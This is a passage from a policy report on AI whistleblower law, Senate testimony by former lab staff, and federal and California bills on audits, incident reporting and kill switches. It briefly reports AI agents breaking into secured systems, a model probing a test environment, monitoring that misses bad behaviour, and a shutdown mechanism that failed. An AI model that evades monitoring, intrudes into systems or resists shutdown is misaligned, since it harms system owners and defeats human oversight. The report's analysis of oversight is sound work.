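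The engineer would have to rely on the bill's wording about danger, because the part on security lapses covers people getting hold of a model, and her worry is about a model getting into other people's systems. The Institute for Law & AI considers the danger wording the most important part of the bill because a whistleblower using it would not have to point to any breach of law.

The standard of "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues report that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe. But the danger must be specific, which rules out some warnings. A report that a named test environment has a particular weakness, with logs showing that the model has already probed it, would be much easier to defend than a forecast that people could lose control of AI by the end of 2027.

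The phrase about a company's failure to respond is harder to apply. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete it, arguing that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This somewhat overstates the burden. The bill also protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting such a failure, so the engineer could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected.

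But the phrase also creates a timing problem, because the first person to notice a danger reports it before the company has had a chance to respond. The company's lawyers could argue that it had not yet failed to do anything, and that the law therefore did not protect the first warning. A judge might well reject that argument because it defeats the purpose of the law, but few employees would want to be the test case.

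The bill would protect people who report a problem to a supervisor, a colleague with the power to deal with it, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It does not list journalists, support organisations or outside evaluators, so it would not have covered Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR.

An employee could not sign these rights away in a confidentiality agreement or in a contract that requires arbitration before going to court. In arbitration, a private decision-maker settles the dispute, usually confidentially. An employee who had agreed to arbitration could still take a retaliation claim through the bill's public process.

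### What a winner would get

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision after 180 days, and the employee had not delayed it in bad faith, the employee could take the case to a federal court and a jury. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* supports this option because administrative cases often drag on.

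Under the bill, AI employees may have only 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, which they must do before they can sue. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law that gives workers 90 days to file. If the same deadline applied to AI staff, someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer might already be too late. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) contrasts the bill's six-year period for making a claim with the three years that federal employees generally have, but the six years apply to lawsuits, not to the initial complaint.

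An employee who wins their case would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill does not provide a reward for reporting.

Whether lost pay includes shares could matter more than the doubling. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer on that pay gets half of it in shares and is out of work for a year, twice the cash salary is about $557,000, while twice the full package is about $1.1 million. Courts have sometimes awarded lost equity as damages, but they have also called such losses speculative, and a California court recently held that stock options are not wages. The bill could settle the question for AI staff by stating whether lost pay includes equity.

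### Who has to prove what?

Retaliation cases often depend on who has to prove what, and how convincingly. The bill takes its rules on this from the same aviation law. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. SB 53 uses the same two steps.

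Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a report contributed to a dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the employee without it. The employee wins, because 60% meets the employee's burden of proof but falls short of the clear and convincing evidence the company needs. If the employee had to prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the report, the company would win on the same facts.

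These rules would suit a dispute like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, because the bill covers lapses like the weak security at OpenAI that his memo described. Under such a law, if he could prove that OpenAI told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned, the company would need strong evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

The EU directive requires even less proof from employees, who have to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The law presumes that the report led to the harm unless the employer proves that it had other good reasons for its actions.

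Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include a more limited version of that presumption. It would treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer could show otherwise, as California's employment law SB 497 already does for some claims. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could abuse this by filing a safety report first, but the company would have some defence if it had written down its complaints about the employee's work before the report.

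### One warning under eight laws

The table shows when each law would protect the San Francisco engineer if she worked where it applied. The answers assume that she honestly and reasonably believes the model could reach outside systems, and that she knows of no breach of law so far.

| Law | Telling a manager | Telling a regulator | Telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if she works on safety risks and fears a catastrophe | On the same conditions | No |
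| California's general whistleblower law | No | No | No |
| New York Labor Law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, usually after trying the employer first | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (listed companies) | Only if she also suspects that the company is misleading investors | On the same condition | No |
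| EU directive and AI Act | Probably, if a breach of the AI Act is very likely | Probably, on the same condition | Only as a last resort or in an emergency |
| British law | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger | Usually, if the regulator is on an official list | Only under strict conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Probably, if the company has failed to respond | Probably, on the same condition | No |

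The federal bill would help her most if she stayed in California. Her legal protection there now depends on whether her job involves safety and how many people she thinks the model could hurt. Under the bill, a colleague who repaired the company's servers could report the same weakness with the same protection.

### Gaps and objections

Gitau and colleagues want the bill enacted but propose about a dozen changes. The one most relevant to outside oversight would protect evaluators by covering anyone with written permission to use a non-public system. As written, the bill covers people whom an employer pays, either as employees or as independent contractors. A researcher at a nonprofit that tests a developer's models, often without payment, has no such relationship with the developer. If that researcher discovered that the company had left bad results out of its safety report, the bill would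 not clearly stop the company from retaliating.

Financial whistleblowers faced a similar problem under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 people who filed complaints had their cases dismissed, many because they worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 that it also covers contractors' employees. AI evaluators could wait years for a similar correction if Congress leaves them out of whistleblower protections now.

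Confidentiality agreements are another weakness. The bill would stop a company from enforcing one against somebody who had made a protected report, but many people never make a report. Sayidali and colleagues cite a Government Accountability Office report from March 2026, which found that sweeping agreements discourage staff even when no court would enforce them, because staff don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC already prohibits agreements that impede reports to it, even if they haven't silenced anyone. One company paid $18 million for breaking this rule in fiscal year 2024. A similar rule for AI would put the risk on the company that wrote the contract instead of the employee who has to guess what it allows.

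The bill has no fines for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. They also propose prison for managers who knowingly retaliate, with terms of up to five years if the employee had reported a serious danger. They point out that a payout of $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. But a company with sales of $50 billion could be fined $500 million, an enormous sum for one disputed dismissal. A fine that large might make employers afraid to dismiss people who really had leaked secrets, so the agency would need to scale fines to the harm.

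Foreign workers would still be exposed, because the bill does not expressly cover immigration status. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years if their employer withdraws its sponsorship, with extensions while their complaint is pending. They would also let staff keep their jobs during a case if there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. Both changes would help people who can't wait for a verdict, since a case could take three years and a worker who loses sponsorship could have to leave the country after 60 days.

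The bill covers breaches of federal law but not of state law, although states have passed most of the specific rules on frontier AI. An employee who reported that a company had ignored SB 53 would therefore have to rely on California's protection or argue separately that there was a danger. The bill also doesn't expressly protect someone who refuses an unlawful order or helps a colleague prepare a report.

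Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who go public if they had tried official channels without success, reasonably believed that those channels would be useless or lead to retaliation, or saw an imminent and serious danger. They concede that this would be unprecedented in the US. This is their most contentious proposal because nobody can take back a trade secret after a newspaper has printed it. The case for it is strongest in an emergency, when an agency may need weeks to respond to a danger that is only days away.

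The main objection to the bill as it stands also concerns trade secrets. OnLabor describes a trade-off between protecting employees who disclose useful information and companies' legitimate secrets, though it concludes that the bill safeguards both. The bill limits the risk by allowing disclosures only to officials and people inside the company. But an employee could choose any member of Congress, and nobody can sue members for what they reveal in a floor speech.

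On Lawfare's podcast episode *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said he could see no giveaway to industry in the bill and that, at most, "it doesn't go far enough". A more practical concern is that agencies could receive many mistaken or trivial reports, and protecting whistleblowers doesn't give agencies the staff to work out which reports matter.

### Where the bill stands

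Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. The following month, 22 groups, including Psst.org, wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. A matching House bill has support from both parties.

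In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as essential, so smaller measures often pass as part of it. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote.

In late September, Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reports. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks it. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

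The defence bill is also in difficulty. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that lawmakers had very little time left to agree on it and were divided over spending and possible military action against Iran. If neither measure passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, both will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

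Another bipartisan plan, the Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes it as a 269-page draft that its sponsors later split into 11 bills. For three years, the draft would also override state laws on how companies build AI models, and one sponsor's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

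In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups objected to an earlier push to override state AI laws, arguing that it would remove protections for AI staff that no federal law replaced. The 2026 draft would spare some state laws that apply to every industry, which might save New York's and Illinois' whistleblower acts. SB 53's staff protections are more vulnerable because they apply only to AI companies. If Congress overrode them without replacing them, the engineer in San Francisco could lose the limited protection she has now.

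## How has staff testimony been used in Washington?

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at leading AI companies or helped govern one. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024). A year earlier, he and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had published a framework for regulating AI that included an independent oversight body and legal liability for developers. Three of the four witnesses praised this existing plan.

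### Four witnesses in 2024

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Toner (2024) told senators in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that people in Washington often treated AGI as science fiction or marketing, while scientists at the companies were seriously trying to build it. She said that at some companies the launch date determined how much safety work staff could fit in, and that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

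She asked Congress to require developers to disclose their safety tests, their internal use of models and any incidents. She also wanted audits of some systems, a federal authority to license the auditors, and protection for whistleblowers whose concerns existing law did not cover. She saw audits as a middle way between secrecy and full openness, because a company could show an auditor confidential material without publishing it. She admitted she did not know how long the country had to prepare for AI smarter than people, or how hard such AI would be to control.

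William Saunders, the former Superalignment researcher, made the most specific accusation. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 warning to OpenAI directors about weak security gives the claim some support, although both men had worked on the same team. Saunders thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, by September 2027. He asked for outside tests before and after release, with shared results, and for an independent oversight organisation. He also said that staff who wanted to report a problem needed legal protection and a clear person to contact.

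In *Written Testimony*, Margaret Mitchell (2024), whom Google dismissed in 2021, said that pay rises and promotions there had pushed people to launch as much as possible, and that nobody wins promotion for "the bad headlines that never exist". She and her colleagues had tried to work within that system by inventing model cards, documents about a model's uses and limits that staff could launch like a product. She wanted developers to record the foreseeable harms of a large system before building it, and outside auditors to check their work, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. She also wanted a government-backed channel for technology whistleblowers, like the SEC's for finance. As far as she could tell, existing protections were virtually meaningless, because a company could punish a whistleblower and give a different legal reason for doing so.

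David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta until 2023, on teams that Meta had since disbanded. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), he called voluntary self-regulation a myth. He said that when Facebook reduced viral videos in 2018, TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook was now promoting the same kind of video to win users back. This is the race argument applied to social media, though TikTok may have succeeded for other reasons. Harris asked that developers be liable for their products and that AI-generated content carry hard-to-remove data identifying it. He also warned that company lobbyists often arrive late in the drafting of a law and change each "shall" to "may".

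Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all wanted outsiders to check the developers. Hawley and Blumenthal later went further with a bill that would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before releasing it. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objected that the department could then nationalise a technology it considered too dangerous, which would discourage companies from advancing the field.

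### Congress after Coxon's posts

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got the attention of many more lawmakers. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, because it included people who seldom spoke forcefully about AI.

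Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on *The View* that "this is scary stuff". Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who was working with him on a bill, said "we need to act now and not wait". Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* includes both quotations and also quotes the policy adviser Sam Silverman as saying that most politicians had never before heard from a researcher. Blumenthal and Hawley, however, had heard from several two years earlier.

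Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote that "Congress needs to convene a special session on AI" but named no bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his existing proposal for an emergency shutdown mechanism. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would soon introduce legislation "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether". Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, already had an audit bill before the House.

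Most of these statements were about AI rather than Coxon or his colleague Evan Hubinger. The only member Solender quoted commenting directly on Coxon was a senior Democrat on a House committee, who asked not to be named and said "I think he's wrong". The same person said extreme predictions usually undermined the credibility of whoever made them, but still supported a special committee on AI.

Republican leaders showed less urgency. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported. The House had four working days left before the midterm elections, and Johnson planned to spend some of them on a narrower bill about data centres.

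### What the bills would require

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed plan for outside checks. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four other House members. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license "independent verification organisations" to assess the largest developers. According to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, the Commerce Department would decide what technical qualifications these organisations need and how independent they must be of the developers they assess.

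Developers would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they used only in-house. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation per day for breaking these reporting rules, so a company that left one violation uncorrected for a year could owe $365 million.

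Under the bill, the licensed organisations would examine a company, but only the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict work on a model, including its internal use, if that work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover the period before release, when outsiders know least. But the threshold is high. If an assessor found that a developer's monitoring missed a third of the bad behaviour in its tests, the finding would be serious, but it would not by itself prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

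*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, identifies another weakness in the bill. The bill defines a frontier model as one whose training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the Under Secretary could raise this cutoff but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models could escape the rules until Congress changed the law.

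An earlier draft, part of the Great American AI Act, met resistance from several sides. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. Saxena found that the part that would override state laws drew the most opposition. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported both versions, in part because he wanted a single national standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, he said that advice from researchers and civil-society groups had improved the bill.

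Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of advanced systems to keep a technical means of shutting them down, which could include cutting off users. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The bill addresses a real weakness, but a developer can have a shutdown mechanism without knowing whether it works. OpenAI's automatic shutdown had already failed once, on a model still in training. An outside tester could look for such failures in advance.

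In the Senate, Cruz, Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, discussed making developers prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary could demand this proof and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators had not settled what would count as reasonable, or what role the courts should have if the government wanted to block a release.

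Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. Agents had already entered secured systems without permission by September 2026, so the bill could affect systems much closer to today's than its title suggests.

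| Proposal | Role for outsiders | When it became public | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed organisations assess the largest developers | Draft on 4 June, bill on 23 July | Introduced in the House; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Officials can order a shutdown after certain catastrophes | 23 July | Introduced in the House; Lieu plans to keep pushing it |
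| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Government auditors can test products | Under discussion by July | Talks had stalled by late September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency must exist before advanced work resumes | Announced on 3 September | Introduced in both chambers; not law |

### 29 September 2026

By the end of September, Cruz and Klobuchar had said that no Senate committee would act on their bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a text and that he was "frustrated by that".

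On the day that interview appeared, Cruz blocked another AI bill. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz may have wanted to protect his own negotiations, since his committee oversees the department that would probably run any testing programme. Warner said he would keep trying.

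At the White House that Tuesday, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names them as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign. The one-page text, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four things:

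1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and make sure they do not break into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

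Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring often failed, the directors would hear about it, but the company would not have to tell a regulator. The directors could decide that a small repair was enough and let the release go ahead.

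A company that broke a voluntary promise would risk losing the trust of customers, investors and staff, but only if they found out. Outsiders might depend on an employee to tell them that the auditor had never seen an important system. That employee could have little legal protection, because breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal.

### Can the companies police themselves?

Supporters of the accord can point out that the companies signed it three weeks after Coxon resigned, while Congress was still arguing about definitions. The companies also know their systems better than any official does, and they agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the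 accord only "a start". The companies accepted in its text that lawmakers may later make the same steps compulsory, so the accord could give Congress a tested model to copy.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about monitoring, which is an argument against self-policing. The accord's second commitment is meant to prevent executives from dismissing such warnings, but it relies on the same executives to give the internal team its power. Two days after the signing, news broke that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

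Competition also weakens voluntary commitments. Harris told the Senate in 2024 that companies' voluntary commitments to the Biden White House were positive but not enough. Four of the companies that signed the 2026 accord have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. A law would bind all the companies at once, including Microsoft and any new company that had never visited the White House.

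Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). This difficulty affects government inspectors as much as company staff. It is a good reason to give outsiders access early, while they can still learn how the systems work, but it does not prove that a regulator would understand those systems better than the developer.

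Trump suggested on 14 September that he would not sign new AI rules, saying existing powers were adequate. He also found it suspicious that industry leaders would ask for regulation that could ruin them. Amodei had just published an essay urging a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed with him. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can welcome rules that hurt smaller rivals more. But that concern applies poorly to the FRONTIER Act, because its audit duty would fall only on the largest developers.

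### Quoted or influential?

Lawmakers can quote a warning without changing their plans, so showing influence would require a vote, a clause in a bill or an official decision that would have been different without the warning. Most of the main bills don't meet that standard because they were already public or planned before Coxon spoke out. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft three months before he resigned, and Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill six weeks before. Sanders and Casar announced their ban five days before his first post. Thune had told Reuters in July that his bill would address catastrophic risks.

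Congress also had other reasons to act. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's incidents had become public in July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bills and White House talks on voluntary standards that month. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts.

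Some of the 2024 testimony resembles later legislation. Toner asked for a federal authority to license auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would create one. But IAPP's *A view from DC* traces the audit requirement in the June draft to a bill that Illinois lawmakers had just passed. Toner may have helped make the idea familiar, or she and the bill's drafters may have borrowed it from financial regulation, where licensed auditors are common.

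The FRONTIER Act had five co-sponsors besides Obernolte when he introduced it and 11 by mid-November. Coxon's posts may have persuaded some of the new co-sponsors, but so may the rogue agents, the executives' call for a slowdown or the election. Nobody can tell which of these mattered without knowing when and why each member joined.

The accord has a slightly stronger connection to staff warnings. Trump held the summit after the companies' leaders had proposed slowing down, and Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon left his company. Coxon may have hastened both the summit and the essay. But Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and the White House was already discussing voluntary standards with the companies, so some accord might have come anyway.

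Staff have had a more visible effect on the questions Congress asks. The letter House Democrats sent OpenAI in October depended on what staff had reported. It asked about the company's dismissed researchers and the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring. Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to Altman the day after Coxon's posts, but their letters were about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which other people had exposed. Investigators can follow up a specific account of an ignored warning by requesting evidence such as the emails in which executives replied, but Coxon's fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade doesn't point them to any particular document.

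### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined two issues, so some of those voters may have been angry about electricity prices and cared little about loss of control. An AP-NORC poll in September is more useful for judging views on the pace of development. In that poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

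The election may affect the bills more than any warning from staff. In September, several Democrats said they would take up AI in 2027 if they won. Democrats will decide which bills get hearings from January, but Trump can still veto what they pass. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and up to 11 in the Senate.

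Some Republicans, including Obernolte and Moran, already support parts of the agenda. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. By 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The leading ideas included continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and a shutdown mechanism. Members had not agreed whether federal rules should replace state ones, or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee.

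Sanders called AI a national emergency that week and again urged a ban on superintelligence. A new group called Irreplaceable began campaigning to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws. Purser was more hopeful about compromise than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and several states had passed laws.

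## How has staff testimony been used in states, cities and courts?

State lawmakers acted sooner than Congress. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, about three weeks before Helen Toner, William Saunders and two others testified to the US Senate. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) adds that the bill would have clarified developers' legal liability for harm, and that several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it.

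### Two staff letters and a veto

OpenAI was one of the opponents. On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, then its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. He warned that a state law could slow progress and push engineers and companies out of California.

Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo answered the next day in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders. They said they had left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. They wrote that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They argued that California could not wait for Congress because it had shown no willingness to pass a meaningful law. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position.

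The two men knew how OpenAI had treated its own safety rules, which is relevant to whether the public could rely on the company's voluntary promises. They had no special knowledge of whether a state or the federal government should regulate AI. Their forecast about Congress has been correct so far, since Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law more than two years later.

On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test for such dangers. Their view on feasibility was the most useful to a governor, because some of them did this kind of work.

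Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, he called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, so he accepted that there was a risk, but the staff had not persuaded him that this bill was the right response.

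### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to suggest workable rules. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. The group studied the bill's weaknesses and took comments from more than 60 experts, TIME reported.

Ramirez (2025) reports in *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* that the group, in its March 2025 draft, asked lawmakers to consider making companies disclose risks, having an independent third party evaluate models and protecting whistleblowers. Toner had asked the Senate for much the same six months earlier. But SB 1047 already included outside audits and whistleblower protection, and Wiener had introduced it four months before the Right to Warn letter. The group could have taken these ideas from the bill, from staff or from older industries.

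Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes it as adopting key elements of the experts' report. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and report certain incidents to the state. The law also protects some whistleblowers. Governor of California (2025) adds that the public can report incidents, and that a state department must recommend updates to the law every year.

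Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that the law omits the shutdown requirement and compulsory audits that had appeared in earlier proposals. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, one draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. The auditor would have had access to any material it reasonably needed, and the attorney general would have received the results. Legislators therefore kept the disclosure that insiders had asked for but dropped the outside check on whether the disclosures were true.

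### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's posts, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of them, connected it with the news. He said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that "just this week we learned" powerful AI systems pose real threats to humanity.

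Coxon can't have influenced the text, however, because the state Senate had already given McNerney's bill its final approval on 30 August. The vote was 37 to none, according to the legislative history in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). McNerney traced the bill's main idea to Newsom's expert group. The Assembly committee's analysis in July quoted an essay in which Dario Amodei said frontier models should have to pass tests and audits, as aircraft do, but it cited no warning from researchers at his company or its competitors.

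The two laws set up a profession of AI auditors before anyone has to hire one. Starting in 2029, AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, bars unregistered auditors from checking whether a company's internal controls meet state law. An auditor might check whether a developer has a working system for spotting and reporting the incidents that SB 53 covers. Each report must describe what the auditor examined and found, how the company should fix any weaknesses, and whether it followed its own safety standards, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

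SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. The state will designate some auditors as "independent verification organisations" if they show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The company under review may pay them at market rates, but no payment may depend on the result.

Auditors also may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit where a financial or personal interest would compromise them. They can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. The successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier version of the bill would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards. Under the final version, an auditor could hope for a well-paid job at a developer while auditing it, as long as nobody discussed the job until the audit was over.

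The bigger weakness is that SB 813 expressly makes hiring an auditor voluntary. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the yearly report that a designated organisation must send the state covers its methods and funding, not its findings about any developer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the existence of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives a careful company a reason to commission one, but a company that expects a bad result can choose not to.

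Business groups objected to an earlier version of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the proposed seven-member commission could master AI in medicine, transport and every other field. Lawmakers then dropped the commission and gave the work to an existing agency, advised by groups that must include engineers from rival companies and AI safety experts. TechNet, a trade association, warned that each state would invent its own standards. In an earlier letter about AB 1405, the two groups and their allies had called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". If they are right, it makes sense to license auditors before requiring audits, but frontier developers can then go years without an audit.

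### Newsom changes course

Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom ordered officials to carry them out sooner. His order is the clearest official sign that insiders influenced state policy. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists recent break-ins by AI agents and attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and states that these had led "some within the AI industry, including company leaders," to call for slower development and stricter rules.

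The order brought forward the deadline for the criteria for verification organisations from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for the auditor registry from January 2029 to December 2027. It also asked officials to study four changes to the law:

1. Place verification organisations inside large developers to carry out regular audits.
2. Have them verify developers' safety frameworks and risk reports.
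3. Require a "kill switch" for frontier models and keep testing that it works.
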